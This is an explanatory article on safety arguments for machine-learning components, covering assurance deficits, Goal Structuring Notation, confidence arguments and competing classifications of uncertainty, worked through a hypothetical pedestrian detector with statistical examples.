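# Sources of uncertainty in machine-learning components and how they become assurance deficits

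## What a safety argument is and what an assurance deficit is

A safety argument is structured reasoning from evidence, such as test results and design analyses, to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in some part of that argument. Safety engineers developed both ideas for conventional systems, such as aircraft software and medical devices, and now apply them to machine-learning components. These components introduce their own gaps because the scenes they observe are noisy, their training data are limited, people mislabel some of the examples, and conditions on the road change after testing. Anyone who writes or reviews a safety argument has to work out which claim each of these problems weakens, and by how much.

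### Learned components

Developers build a supervised machine-learning component from labelled examples. They collect inputs, such as photographs, and people label each one with the answer they believe is correct. A training procedure then adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. Afterwards, the developers run the model on labelled examples they held back from training and count its mistakes.

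In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the line that closes a valve above a certain pressure and compare it with the requirement. A trained model has no such line. Its parameters jointly produce an answer, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can, however, measure how the model behaves. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that the assurance of machine learning, unlike that of traditional software, will require statistical arguments about residual failure rates, meaning how often the finished system still goes wrong.

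### Safety arguments and Goal Structuring Notation

Early methods of assurance consisted of rules that engineers drew from past accidents. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that such rules do nothing to anticipate new ways of going wrong, and that this matters more as systems become less like their predecessors. Even the modern guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, with 71 objectives for the most critical software, give no explicit account of why meeting the objectives is enough. A safety argument supplies that account. (Engineers call the argument together with its evidence a safety case, or an assurance case where the property at issue may be something other than safety.)

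Many of them draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York and whose standard the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives a small fragment of such a diagram. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. Below it is a strategy, "argument over all hazards", which records the reasoning that connects the claim to its sub-claims. There are two sub-claims, one for the mitigation of each hazard. A context element beside the strategy refers to the hazard list, which defines "all hazards". At the bottom, a solution, GSN's word for a reference to evidence, supports the sub-claim about the first hazard. The sub-claim about the second hazard has no support yet, which is easy to see in the diagram.

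SCSC stresses that GSN only documents an asserted argument and does not establish its truth. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) observes that widely used notations such as GSN typically lack an operational semantics for deriving confidence, meaning a fixed rule for computing from the diagram how strongly to believe the top claim. Most steps in a safety argument are inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable without proving it, and Rushby concedes that there is no generally agreed method for assessing such arguments.

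### The 2011 definition of an assurance deficit

According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), the safety standard UL 4600 counts an argument as valid if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. Real arguments tend to fall short of this. Hawkins and colleagues list ways software testing alone can fail to support the claim based on it: the test cases may miss part of the safety requirements, the testers may have run a different version of the software, or somebody may have corrupted the results between collection and analysis. The writer of the argument usually does not know whether any of this happened.

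They therefore define an assurance deficit as any "knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". One of their examples is the claim that a piece of source code will always return a value. An infinite loop would make the claim false, and nobody has done the analysis that would find one. The deficit is the missing analysis. The code may well have no such loop, in which case the claim is true, but the argument has a gap until somebody checks.

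An assurance deficit is something people do not know about a system, whereas a defect is something wrong with the system itself. The definition is very broad. No inductive argument gives total confidence, so every assertion in one has some deficit, and Hawkins and colleagues even count the possibility that a commercial word processor garbled a design document. To judge which deficits matter, they ask how likely it is that filling the gap would reveal evidence against the assertion, and how much of the remaining argument depends on that assertion.

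### Why the confidence argument stands apart

People writing safety arguments used to put everything into one structure. A claim that the brakes engage within a certain time would sit next to a claim that the testers had the right qualifications. Both bear on safety in some way, but Hawkins and colleagues blame the practice of including material on that basis alone. If anything that might bear on safety can go in, people add material "just in case", the argument grows, and nobody notices when elements it needs are missing. They note that Charles Haddon-Cave highlighted many of these problems in his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

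Their remedy is to write two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must have a direct role in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument contains the reasons for believing the assertions in the safety argument, including the testers' qualifications. For each assertion, it must persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing it, that the author has identified its deficits, and that the remaining deficits are no cause for concern.

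The case for the split rests mostly on reasoning. The only practical support Hawkins and colleagues offer is "preliminary experience" of clearer and smaller arguments, and a worked example about a hypothetical insulin pump. Still, the split makes deficits easier to track because it ties each one to a specific place in the argument.

### Assurance claim points and the three kinds of assertion

An assurance claim point marks an assertion in the safety argument that a confidence argument has to support. It appears in the diagram as a small black square on the link between two elements. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of assurance claim point.

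An asserted inference links a claim to its sub-claims. In the fragment above, the asserted inference is that mitigating every listed hazard is enough to make the system acceptably safe. Someone could accept each sub-claim and still doubt that together they justify the claim.

When an author links an argument to background information, they assert that the information fits. This assertion is called an asserted context. The insulin-pump argument, for example, refers to a description of the patients who will use the pump and the places where they will use it. Using the pump outside the expected environments might invalidate the safety claim, however good the rest of the argument is.

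An asserted solution is the link between a claim and its evidence. If engineers cite stress tests to show that a part withstands the forces it will meet in operation, they assert that stress tests can show this and that the testers followed the procedure faithfully.

A document cited as a context or solution must be both trustworthy and appropriate to the argument. The pump's design documentation, for example, would be untrustworthy if the file were corrupted. If patients had altered their pumps, even a flawless file could be inappropriate, because it would not describe the altered pumps.

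Rushby accepts only part of this scheme. He agrees that claims about confidence belong outside the main structure, but he would attach them only to evidence. He argues that GSN already has an element for justifying a strategy, and that a justification is a different kind of object from a claim. He also follows a proposal by Patrick Graydon, a co-author of the 2011 paper, that a context element should only explain what a term means. A definition cannot be true or false, so such an element needs no claim about confidence.

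The objection is correct on that reading of context, but the doubt remains. If "the operating environment" means whatever a certain document describes, the argument must state elsewhere, as an assumption or a sub-claim, that customers will use the product in that environment, and that statement can be false. GSN's maintainers added claim points in the third version of the standard, as SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) records. They nevertheless chose to allow them on links to context as well as on links to sub-claims and evidence. This wider scheme seems more useful for machine learning, where much of the doubt concerns whether the conditions of use match the conditions of the test.

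### A pedestrian detector as the running example

Consider a hypothetical component, much simpler than anything a manufacturer would deploy. A camera looks forward from a vehicle, and for each image the component decides whether a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path. It answers yes or no. Its developers claim an error rate below 1% of images. Their safety argument has five elements:

- The claim: under the described operating conditions, the component is acceptably safe as the vehicle's means of noticing pedestrians in its path.
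- The first sub-claim: the component answers wrongly on fewer than 1% of images.
- The second sub-claim: the component answers soon enough for the vehicle to stop.
- The evidence, which supports both sub-claims: a test report on 10,000 labelled images, with 70 wrong answers and a response time for each image.
- The context: a description of the operating conditions, namely city streets, daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour.

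The test found 70 errors in 10,000 images, a rate of 0.7%. If the true error rate were 1% and the images were independent draws from the conditions of use, only about one such test in a thousand would come out this well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The argument therefore looks sound, but three assurance claim points mark where it might not be.

ACP1 is on the link between the claim and the two sub-claims, and marks an asserted inference. The error rate counts missed pedestrians and needless alarms alike, and the assurance deficit is that the developers do not know how many of the errors were of each kind. This deficit could be serious. If a pedestrian was in the path in 70 of the 10,000 test images, a component that always answered "no" would have had the same error rate, so both sub-claims could be true of a component that never detects a pedestrian.

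The assertion at ACP2, on the link to the description of the operating conditions, is that the description fits the vehicle's actual use. Suppose the developers wrote the description from recordings they made in summer, and nobody has checked whether it leaves out anything the vehicle will meet in other seasons, such as glare from a low winter sun.

ACP3 marks the asserted solution, on the link between the first sub-claim and the test report. The deficit here is that nobody has measured how many of the test labels are wrong. Suppose 1% of them are wrong, or 100 images. The 70 recorded errors are disagreements with the labels, so the true number of errors could be anywhere from 30, if every disagreement fell on a wrong label, to 170, if none did. The claimed limit of 100 is inside that range.

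A full argument would also have a claim point for the link between the second sub-claim and the test report. Hawkins and colleagues accept that defending every assertion in this way may be impractical in a large argument. In that case, they advise starting with the assertions on which the most significant reductions of risk depend.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

Claim points group doubts by the assertion they weaken, but machine-learning researchers more often group them by the kind of ignorance involved, and they frequently use three terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that a given probabilistic model treats as irreducible; *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) ties it to random events that nobody can control. Epistemic uncertainty is a known lack of knowledge about a model or its parameters that more information could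 reduce, although *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that gathering this information may be intractable in practice even when it is possible in principle. Ontological uncertainty is being unaware that some relevant aspect of the world exists, so that the model leaves it out. This would happen with the pedestrian detector if its developers had never thought of low sun and nobody had raised it.

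## Doubt about the component and doubt about the argument

A safety argument depends on how often a component makes mistakes and on how well its developers know that rate. People easily confuse the two because a test report gives both in the same few numbers. A component can make many mistakes at a rate its developers have measured precisely, while another can have no recorded mistakes because hardly anyone has tested it.

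### What a test result reveals about an error rate

Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 100,000 images and counts 500 errors, a rate of 0.5%. If the images are independent draws from the conditions of use, the standard error of this estimate is the square root of 0.005 × 0.995 / 100,000, or about 0.022 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from 0.456% to 0.544%, so the team knows the error rate well even though the detector errs often.

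Another team tests its detector on 50 images and finds no errors. The formula above would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the test leaves no uncertainty. The team instead needs to find the error rate at which a detector would have only a 5% chance of passing. With a true error rate of p, the chance of 50 right answers in a row is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.058, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%, almost six times the claimed limit of 1%. A detector with an error rate of exactly 1% would get through this test without a mistake about three times in five. The team would need 299 images without an error to bring the bound below 1%.

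The detector with 500 recorded errors has good support for the claim, and the one with none has very little. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) object for a similar reason to relying on single figures such as accuracy, because they give only a partial and indirect view of the true risk. The problem grows as the target gets stricter. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* requires the variance of an estimate to suit the rate that developers want to demonstrate. Supporting a claim of one error in a million images would take about three million images without an error.

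An error rate of 0.5% is a property of the component rather than an assurance deficit, and the safety argument has to show that the vehicle can tolerate it. The shortage of evidence after 50 images is an assurance deficit, and it belongs at ACP3, the claim point between the error-rate sub-claim and the test report. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) likewise uses claim points to mark where readers need further assurance about the data and the learning process.

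### The safety contract and the failure rate

Sampling error is only part of what developers do not know. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, start from an ideal called a safety contract and weaken it until it becomes something a team can measure. For a model M and the set I of all possible inputs, the contract is:

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

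A(i) means that the input i meets the assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the system. G(i, M(i)) means that the model's output for i meets the guarantees. In the running example, A limits the contract to the described operating conditions, and G requires the correct yes-or-no answer. A single wrong answer in dry daylight would therefore breach the contract, which doesn't cover answers at night.

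No realistic model can satisfy this, so Burton and Herd replace "every" with a probability. Let p(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. They count the model as acceptably safe if:

(Σ p(i) over inputs that meet A and G) ÷ (Σ p(i) over inputs that meet A) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability of meeting the guarantees, which would be 99% for the pedestrian detector. The weights p(i) make an error on a common kind of image count for more than an error on a rare one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "probability of misclassification per random input" for this kind of failure rate, and "operational profile" for how often the inputs occur.

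Nobody knows these weights for city traffic, so developers count test results instead. The estimated failure rate is:

λ = (number of test inputs that meet A but violate G) ÷ (number of test inputs that meet A)

The running example has 70 errors in 10,000 images, so λ is 0.7%. This calculation gives every test image the same weight, which assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Burton and Herd acknowledge that this assumption may not hold.

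A test can understate a detector's error rate on the road if the test images don't represent road conditions. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test images show a street in deep shadow, and the detector is wrong on 20 of them. It makes another 50 errors on the remaining 9,900 images, so its test error rate is 0.7%. If deep shadow appears in 5% of images on the road, the error rate there is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.505%, or about 1.5%. The detector then fails to meet its claim, even though the test results were correct for every image. Adding a million test images with the same share of deep shadow would still give about 0.7%, with a narrower interval.

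Developers often cannot observe whether the guarantees hold, so they make another substitution and measure a property they expect to accompany the guarantees, such as agreement with the labels.

Burton and Herd use "assurance uncertainty" for the lack of knowledge about the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate. The name fits because the component has some actual failure rate on the road whether or not anyone knows it. The developers' argument infers that rate from the measured one, and they lack grounds for this inference. The actual rate can also be lower than the estimate, if the test contains a larger share of hard images than the road does. The term covers other doubts about the argument too, such as whether its top claim is the right one and whether it will still hold in a few years. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* likewise lists uncertainty in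 the argument separately from uncertainty in the requirements and in the model's performance.

In a talk on *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), Burton concludes that some gap is inevitable for any non-trivial system. Developers have to compensate with conservative assurance methods or with protection elsewhere in the system.

### Four levels of uncertainty

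More test images would narrow the confidence interval but would not address the shadow, so developers need a way to tell such doubts apart. Burton and Herd also describe a regress in which anyone can question the statistical significance of a probability, then the knowledge behind the claim of significance, then the confidence in that knowledge. To organize these doubts, they adopt four levels from the economist Sheila Dow's *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2012). The examples in the table apply the levels to the pedestrian detector.

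| Level | What is uncertain | Example | What developers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcomes, because of randomness in the world | How many errors the detector will make on the next 10,000 images if its true rate is 0.7% | Variance: about 70 errors, with a standard deviation of about 8 |
| 2 | How far to believe a statement, given the evidence | Whether the true rate is below 1% on images like those in the test | A confidence interval: about 0.55% to 0.88% |
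| 3 | Whether the relevant evidence is complete | Whether the test contains as much deep shadow as the road does | Subjective probabilities or other formal measures of belief |
| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | Whether the description of operating conditions leaves out something important, such as low winter sun | At best a subjective ranking |

Statistics computed from the test alone are enough for levels 1 and 2, but level 3 requires someone to make a judgement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* gives the example of a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing. The paper uses subjective logic, a calculus with an explicit quantity for uncommitted belief. The formula for that quantity depends only on the number of observations, and here it gave 0.0008, or almost no uncertainty. The paper then adds a further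 amount by hand to allow, for example, for insufficient knowledge about the quality of the dataset, and the test results cannot determine how large that amount should be.

According to Burton and Herd, reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at level 4. Developers who have never thought of low sun cannot estimate how often it occurs or how many errors it causes. Somebody with other knowledge of the road has to raise it. The doubt about low sun then becomes more like the doubt about shadow, because the team can find out how often low sun occurs and collect images of it. The doubt about any other conditions the team has missed stays at level 4.

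A doubt at any of these levels can be slight or serious. For this, Burton and Herd use a scale that Bradley and Drechsler proposed in *Types of uncertainty* (2014), which grades uncertainty by how much information the person judging has:

- Certainty: full knowledge of the real system.
- Mild uncertainty: enough information for a precise judgement, for example a correct probability.
- Severe uncertainty: enough only for a partial or imprecise judgement.
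- Ignorance: not enough for any judgement.

At the first two levels, the variance or the width of the confidence interval measures how serious a doubt is. The tests on 50 and on 100,000 images both leave a doubt at level 2, but the doubt is far more serious after 50 images.

Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at each of the four levels. This is hard to reconcile with their account of level 4. If mild uncertainty requires a precise judgement and level 4 allows no reliable numbers, few arguments about city traffic could qualify. The definition works better if a precise judgement need not be numerical, but reviewers would then have to agree on when a qualitative judgement is precise enough, and the scale has no rule for that. The scale seems more useful for locating a doubt, as the paper does in a table of issues in pedestrian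 recognition, than for certifying that an argument is good enough.

### Components that report their own uncertainty

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and the rest of the system may act on it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an emergency braking system that could assign confidence levels to the position and motion of nearby objects and use them to select its action. The score is then part of the system's behaviour. If it is too low, the vehicle may fail to brake for a real pedestrian, just as it would if the model missed the pedestrian entirely. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* includes the score among the properties that a contract can guarantee. About 80% of the detections a model makes with a score of 0.8, for example, should be correct.

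The score becomes evidence once a claim relies on it. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector add a claim that the vehicle slows down whenever the detector is likely to be wrong, and they cite low scores as the sign of a likely error. This is a new asserted solution, and it needs its own confidence argument to show that low scores do accompany errors on the road. Burton and Herd warn that a network's predicted probabilities do not necessarily indicate how likely the network is to be right. Developers can adjust the scores to match the accuracy observed on a set of labelled data. But *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* points out that such adjustments guarantee nothing outside the distribution of that data, so the support is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where the vehicle may need the scores most.

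Some recent methods bring information from operation into the safety argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a formal basis for computing confidence values over a safety case and linking them to evidence about the model and its operation. *CUBICS* (2026) defines a separate safety contract for each component in each situation, and uses one component's guarantees as evidence for the assumptions of another downstream. An overconfident perception component could therefore also weaken the contracts of components downstream of it.

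The subjective-logic method raises confidence in a claim while a run-time indicator stays within its threshold, and lowers it immediately when the indicator crosses the threshold. The paper mentions the number of low-confidence classifications as one possible indicator. This would be a poor choice for a detector that makes high-confidence errors in deep shadow, because it would produce few low-confidence classifications and confidence in the claim would rise as the errors accumulated. The paper's demonstration avoids this problem by counting missed cones, but that requires the true position of every cone, which the simulator has and a vehicle on a public road does not.

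### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat every probability as a degree of belief. The chance that the detector errs on the next image and confidence in the test report are then both degrees of belief, so it is unclear why anyone should distinguish them. The LessWrong post *Risk and uncertainty* makes a related argument against the division between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. It argues that estimates lie on a continuum, from those with a very good basis to those with hardly any.

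For a single image, doubt about the component and doubt about the argument combine into one probability. If every error rate was equally plausible before the test, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of an error on the next image as (errors + 1) / (images + 2). This is 1/52, or 1.9%, for a detector that made no errors in 50 images, and also 1.9% for one that made 1,922 errors in 100,000 images. The second detector's error rate is almost certainly above 1%, so reducing it below 1% would take a better model. The first detector's error rate has a 40% chance of already being below 1%, which more testing might confirm.

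A Bayesian can represent this difference within probability theory by keeping the whole distribution over possible error rates, not just its average. Work on conventional systems already draws a similar distinction between doubt about a component and doubt about what people have concluded about it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes a claim about a subsystem's probability of failure and separately gives a probability that the claim is true. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes between the system's actual probability of failure, which assessors probably cannot know, and the probability they calculate from the evidence.

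The objection is right that no sharp boundary separates measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty. Dow's (2019) chapter on Keynes, also titled *Risk and uncertainty*, presents uncertainty as a matter of degree, with quantifiable risk as a special case. But people still have to respond to the two doubts differently, and a commenter on the LessWrong post bases the distinction more on how people manage risk and uncertainty than on how well they can assess likelihoods.

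Justifying the numbers is a harder problem for the Bayesian. The 40% above assumes that all error rates were equally plausible beforehand, and with only 50 images a different assumption could change it greatly. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that the test images resemble real road scenes. A Bayesian can assign a probability to each of these assumptions and reserve some probability for conditions nobody has thought of. But no result from the test of 10,000 images could show whether that last probability should be 1% or 20%.

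## Choosing a classification of uncertainty sources

Developers who write down every doubt about a component soon have a long list, and they need to sort it before they can act on it. Researchers have proposed many classifications for this, and they often put the same doubt in different classes. For someone who records assurance deficits, a useful class leads to a place in the safety argument, suggests what evidence to collect, and makes clear who could collect it. Five doubts about the pedestrian detector show how the main classifications differ:

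- Fog: the camera delivers an image in which fog hides much of the street.
- Wheelchair users: the training data contain very few of them.
- A person pushing a bicycle: some labellers call this person a pedestrian and others do not.
- A misaligned camera: a knock has turned the camera slightly. A turn of one degree misplaces a person 50 metres ahead by almost 90 centimetres, which can move them into or out of the vehicle's path.
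- A new kind of vehicle: after the developers have collected their data, a small stand-up vehicle comes onto the market, and its rider looks much like someone on foot.

### What is wrong with the model

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) sorts uncertainty by what is wrong with a model. In the paper, a model is anything that represents a system, including an equation, a fault tree or an engineer's own understanding. The classes are the aleatoric, epistemic and ontological uncertainty introduced earlier, and the paper explains them with an imaginary universe containing only two planets.

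One model of this two-planet universe uses Newton's laws to calculate every later position exactly from the planets' starting positions and velocities. Another is built by recording, over a long time, how often each planet appears in each region of space. This second model gives only probabilities, so it has aleatoric uncertainty about a planet's position at a given moment, which the Newtonian model does not.

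Epistemic uncertainty can affect both models. The observer has watched for only a limited time, so the recorded frequencies differ somewhat from the true ones, and each new observation tends to narrow the gap. The Newtonian model is inexact if the planets are lumpy bodies instead of ideal points, and correcting it would require knowing how their mass is distributed. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility of a third planet, which neither model contains. If one exists, its pull will eventually produce movements that contradict both models.

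Gansch and Adee, of Bosch, pair these classes with four ways of responding. Prevention avoids the uncertainty, for example by keeping the vehicle off the road in fog. Removal means gaining the missing knowledge, through analysis during design or by observing vehicles in the field. Tolerance means building a system that copes with the uncertainty, perhaps by using several sensors with overlapping fields of view. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains and how much will appear later, which helps a company decide whether to release the product. Gansch and Adee recommend trying prevention first. For ontological uncertainty, they consider field observation better suited than tolerance, which does little because developers can only build in what they know.

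They also try to put a number on ontological uncertainty. Their example is a camera system whose designers planned only for cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something unknown, and that the system reports nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and for 70% of the unknown objects. On these figures, unknown objects make up about 63% of everything the system overlooks. If only 1% of objects were unknown, their share would be about 14%. The result therefore depends heavily on a figure that nobody measured. (The probabilities for unknown objects also add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so the example can only illustrate the method.)

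### Where the doubt arises

Lovell's *A taxonomy of types of uncertainty* (1995) groups uncertainty in decision-making under the world, the evidence and the decision maker. For engineered systems, Burton and Herd adapt these classes to the environment, the observations and the technical system. The environment is uncertain when, like city traffic, it is too complex to model completely. The observations are uncertain because sensors have limited resolution and noisy signals. The technical system adds uncertainty because the algorithms and learned models it uses to interpret the observations may be wrong.

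For machine learning, they translate these classes into the input space and task, the data, and the trained model. Their proposed safety argument has a branch for each. Doubts about the input space and task fall under a claim that the safety requirements are complete, and doubts about the data fall under a claim that the training and test sets are sufficient. Doubts about the model fall under two claims, one about its design and one about its measured performance. A last claim covers problems that emerge in operation, such as a change in the environment or a condition that nobody knew would cause errors.

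The classes are easy to use in a deficit record because of this structure, but they overlap. Fog, for example, is part of the environment and matters because it degrades the observations. Burton and Herd describe doubt about the safety argument as a form of observation uncertainty, since the people who write the argument are observing the component.

### How far use departs from the test

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) presents three classes of uncertainty that Kläs and Vollmer had proposed the same year. The classes depend on how far the conditions of use depart from good test conditions, and each adds to the uncertainty already present.

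Model fit is the uncertainty that remains when the input is good and the model is used for its intended purpose. Developers estimate it from the error rate on test data, with a confidence interval. Data quality is the additional uncertainty caused by poor input, such as a dark or blurred image. If a detector errs on 0.5% of clear images and 4% of dim ones, the extra 3.5 percentage points are due to data quality.

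Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is currently working within the scope its developers intended. A German traffic-sign recogniser on an American road is outside its scope, and a monitor that checks the vehicle's location could detect this. The recogniser can also end up outside its scope within Germany if the signs change. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. He also discusses unrepresentative test data under scope compliance.

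This scheme is attractive because each class has something to measure. Scope compliance is the hardest of the three to measure, since a monitor can only check the boundaries that developers have thought of. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may reveal some of the boundaries they missed.

### Schemes with several dimensions

A single set of classes forces a choice between describing where a doubt comes from and describing what kind of ignorance it is. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* avoids the choice by combining four dimensions that recur in the research literature:

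- Position: whether the uncertainty concerns the environment, the modelling method, the system's functions, its goals or its resources.
- Type: whether it is aleatoric or epistemic.
- Degree: how far people are from knowing, on a scale that runs from no uncertainty through a known gap and an unnoticed gap to one that nobody is able to notice.
- Timing: when in the system's life it emerges, for example while engineers write the requirements or while the system operates.

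The institute's researchers used the scheme to work out which tests would confirm a logistics robot's resilience. The scheme's timing dimension is unusually practical because a mistake in the requirements may only become visible on the road, and the timing entry helps trace it back to the people who wrote them.

The more recent *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) has twice as many dimensions but a different purpose, which is to rate whole AI systems, from rule-based programs to agents built on large language models, at levels from 0 to 5. One dimension is underspecification, which is high when engineers have written few explicit rules for the system's behaviour. The pedestrian detector would be at level 3 because it learned most of its requirements from labelled examples. Another dimension, adaptiveness, takes account of how many kinds of uncertainty a system can handle, including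 sensor faults and unpredictable users. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the scheme on systems such as robotaxis and medical robots.

These ratings can help a reviewer judge how much doubt to expect about a system, but they cannot sort individual doubts. The five doubts about the pedestrian detector all concern the same system, so they would all get the same ratings. The comparison below therefore omits INSYTE.

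### The five doubts under each scheme

This table applies the published definitions to the running example. The last column gives position, type and timing. The degree is a known gap in every case except the new vehicle, where the gap is unnoticed at first.

| Doubt | Gansch and Adee | Burton and Herd | Kläs and Vollmer | Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image in fog | Aleatoric, if the image is the only input | Environment, with an effect on observations | Data quality, or scope compliance if fog is outside the intended scope | Environment; aleatoric; operation |
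| Few wheelchair users in the training data | Epistemic | Observations | Model fit, or scope compliance if the test data also lack them | Functions; epistemic; development |
| Labellers who disagree about a person pushing a bicycle | Aleatoric or epistemic | Observations, or environment if the task is unclear | No good match; model fit is nearest | Goals; aleatoric or epistemic; requirements |
| A misaligned camera | Epistemic | Observations | Data quality | Functions; epistemic; operation |
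| A kind of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected the data | Ontological until somebody notices it | Environment | Scope compliance | Environment; epistemic; operation |

Some of the differences are only in emphasis. For example, a misaligned camera can be an observation problem and lower data quality, and the developers can also lack knowledge of its angle. Other entries depend on a decision the developers have not yet made, and these matter more for a deficit record.

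#### Fog and the choice of model

The uncertainty caused by fog is aleatoric only relative to a given model. Gansch and Adee take this condition from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (*Structural Safety*, 2009). Suppose a vehicle records 1,000 foggy images that look alike, and a pedestrian is in the path in 100 of them. A component that sees only these images can do no better than answer "no pedestrian" every time, and it will be wrong in 10% of cases. More images of the same kind would not lower this error rate. Now suppose the vehicle also has a radar that detects 90 of the 100 pedestrians and raises no false alarms. The error rate falls to 1%, so most of the "irreducible" uncertainty has gone, even though the fog has not changed.

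A deficit record that labels uncertainty "aleatoric" is therefore incomplete unless it also states which inputs the model uses. *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty for the sake of Safety Deep Learning* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) takes dominant aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that the input omits relevant variables, and a natural response is to add a sensor. A reader who doesn't know which inputs the model uses may instead conclude that nothing can be done.

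An assurance deficit arises when the developers have not measured the component's error rate in fog, and this lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. An error rate they have measured well is not an assurance deficit, even if it is high.

The entry under Kläs and Vollmer depends instead on whether "dry weather", the condition to which the running example limits the detector, includes a foggy morning with no rain. If it does, fog is a data quality issue and the test should contain foggy images. If it does not, the vehicle needs a way to recognise fog and stop relying on the detector. The classification cannot settle this, but trying to apply it shows that the description of the operating conditions is incomplete.

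#### Wheelchair users and the meaning of "epistemic"

All the schemes treat the shortage of images of wheelchair users as missing information, but they differ on which information is missing. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 test images show a wheelchair user. Even if the detector recognises all ten, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for such images is 26%, by the method used earlier for a test without errors. More training images would probably improve the model, but lowering that bound requires more test images. Kläs and Vollmer's classes distinguish the shortage of training images from the shortage of test images, while the single term "epistemic" covers both.

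Brando and colleagues split the matter in another way. They write the joint probability of a new input x* and its answer y*, given the training inputs X and answers Y, as

p(x*, y* | X, Y) = p(x* | X) × ∫ p(θ | x*, X, Y) × p(y* | x*, θ, X, Y) dθ

where θ identifies one of the models that the training data allow. The factor p(x* | X) represents what they call domain uncertainty, which is high when the new input is unlike the training inputs. The factor with θ as its outcome represents epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about which model is right. The last factor represents aleatoric uncertainty. For them, the rarity of wheelchair users in the training data is first of all a domain problem, whereas Gansch and Adee would call it epistemic.

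The difference can affect what a team measures. In an illustration with artificial data, Brando and colleagues train several models and find that the models agree closely in a region with few data points. A team that looked only for disagreement between models would have missed this shortage of data. Brando and colleagues also find that other researchers use "data uncertainty" for what they call domain uncertainty, so a record that gives only a class's name may mislead a reader from another research group.

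#### The bicycle and the missing class

Disputed labels are hard to place in Kläs and Vollmer's classification, because its data-quality class concerns the input a model receives in use. A sharp image of someone pushing a bicycle can still have a disputed label. The dispute affects the measured error rate, so model fit is the nearest class, but placing it there suggests that a better model would help.

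Whether the dispute is aleatoric depends on how the developers handle it. When experts disagree about the exact boundary of an object in an image, the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* suggests representing their disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty in the output. Under this approach, if six out of ten labellers say "pedestrian", the model would learn to answer with a probability of 60%. Alternatively, the developers could write a rule that anyone on foot is a pedestrian. Most of the disagreement would then disappear, which means it was epistemic. The rule seems the better choice for a braking decision, since the vehicle must not hit the person whatever the labellers call them. Burton and Herd suggest avoiding the question by requiring the component to detect every obstacle, human or not.

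#### The new vehicle and named unknowns

The new vehicle, like low winter sun, leaves the ontological class once somebody notices it, and so does any doubt specific enough to have its own deficit record. The class can therefore contain only a general entry for conditions that nobody has thought of. That entry is worth having, and Gansch and Adee want the safety case to show that developers have addressed such uncertainty properly, but the entry cannot help sort a list of specific doubts.

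### Which scheme suits a deficit record

Gansch and Adee's classes are the most helpful for choosing a response, because they distinguish doubts that more data would reduce from those that call for a different model or for observation in the field. They are much less helpful for deciding where a doubt belongs in the assurance argument. For example, too few examples of wheelchair users and a misaligned camera are both sources of epistemic uncertainty, but the first concerns the datasets and the second concerns the condition of the vehicle. The classes also do not identify who can act on a doubt.

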